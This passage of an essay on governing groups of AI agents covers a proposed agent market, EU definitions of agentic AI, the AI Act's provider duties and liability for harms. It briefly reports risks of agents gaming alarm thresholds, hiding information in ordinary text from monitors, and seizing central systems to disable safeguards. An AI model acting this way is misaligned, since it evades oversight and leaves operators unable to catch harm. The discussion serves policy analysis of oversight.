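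Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the market. It is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let them cause harm there. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the number of decisions. Safety checks add cost and delay, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Agents may learn to stay just below the thresholds that set off alarms, so the paper recommends keeping some of them secret. Whoever gains control of the market's central systems, which could be a group of agents, could switch off the safeguards.

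The layers also have to fail independently. If each of the four misses 1 in 10 dangerous events, all four together miss only 1 in 10,000 when their failures are unrelated, but 1 in 10 when they all miss the same events. Shared failures are a real concern because the proposal relies on AI systems as judges and monitors, and different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that a group may be easier to govern than one powerful AGI, since overseers can watch messages between agents more easily than what happens inside a single model. But messages reveal only part of what agents are doing, because A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory or plans, and models can hide information in ordinary text. The argument is stronger for a team whose owner can record everything its members do. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that agents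 will work inside the proposed market, but many already act on the open internet.

### Does "agentic" mean more than one agent?

Lawmakers and regulators also have to decide what counts as one system. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven official and industry texts and found that, as of March 2026, no binding legal definition of agentic AI was in wide use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term only for a system that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask".

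Osmond and Jego object that the two European definitions confuse how many agents a system has with what makes it agentic. In their view, a system is agentic if it runs in a loop and can use tools. Under the European definitions, Codex working alone wouldn't be agentic, even if it had permission to change a company's database. A team of models that only exchanged text under a coordinator would count as agentic, although it could do little outside its own discussion.

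They are right that one agent is enough to cause harm, but they go too far in saying that the capacity to cause harm depends on the tools and the loop, not on how many models are involved. In the driving experiment, the danger came from combining two models that followed different rules, not from either model's tools. Regulators need to know what each agent can do and which agents can affect one another.

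The definitions matter less in binding law, because the EU's AI Act doesn't use the term "agentic". It covers both single agents and groups as AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy". It gives some duties to a system's provider, who develops it, and others to its deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division doesn't fit a company that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The maker of the model didn't build the resulting agent, and the company has done much more than use a finished product. They also point out that the Act relies on a system's intended purpose, although nobody can list in advance all the steps an agent might take to achieve it.

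The Act, as adopted in 2024, is clearer about the company than they suggest. A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. These rules seem to fit test case (b), where one company assembles and runs the whole team. In test case (c), each company may have duties for its own agent, but nobody is the provider of the pair, so it is unclear who would have to test what the two agents do together.

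### Who pays when a group causes harm?

According to Hammond and colleagues, it is often unclear who is liable even when a single agent causes harm. Liability commonly depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people should expect from AI agents.

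Testing AI systems as a group could change which failures count as foreseeable. A company that has watched its group of AI systems fail in a test can hardly argue later that the same failure was a surprise. This gives companies a reason not to run the test, unless the law requires it or treats not testing as negligence.

When several companies' agents contribute to a harm, a court must also divide the responsibility. Under joint and several liability, an existing legal rule, the victim can recover the full loss from any of the responsible parties, who can then seek contributions from the others. If three companies are responsible for a $90,000 loss and one is bankrupt, the victim can still collect the full amount from the other two. But the rule helps only after the court has decided that each company is responsible for what its agent did.

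Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model, because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. But a firm has its own money and directors who must obey a court, while a group of AI agents has neither unless people provide them. A firm's liability also doesn't always protect its employees. A delivery driver who carelessly injures someone may be personally liable along with the employer.

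Regulators can test a group of AI systems as one unit without holding the group itself responsible for harm. They already test a whole aircraft even though different firms made its engines and navigation system. Such a test doesn't make the aircraft liable for a crash or excuse the firms that made its parts.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several safeguards that would keep people responsible without making the group a legal person. These would link every agent's identity to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create, and require deposits or insurance for risky work. On a site like Moltbook, where one person may own dozens of agents, a record of ownership could be the only way to find out who is responsible. Making the group a legal person could instead let people avoid responsibility. A company could register its agents as a separate entity with almost no money, give them its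 most dangerous work, and leave any victims unable to collect compensation.
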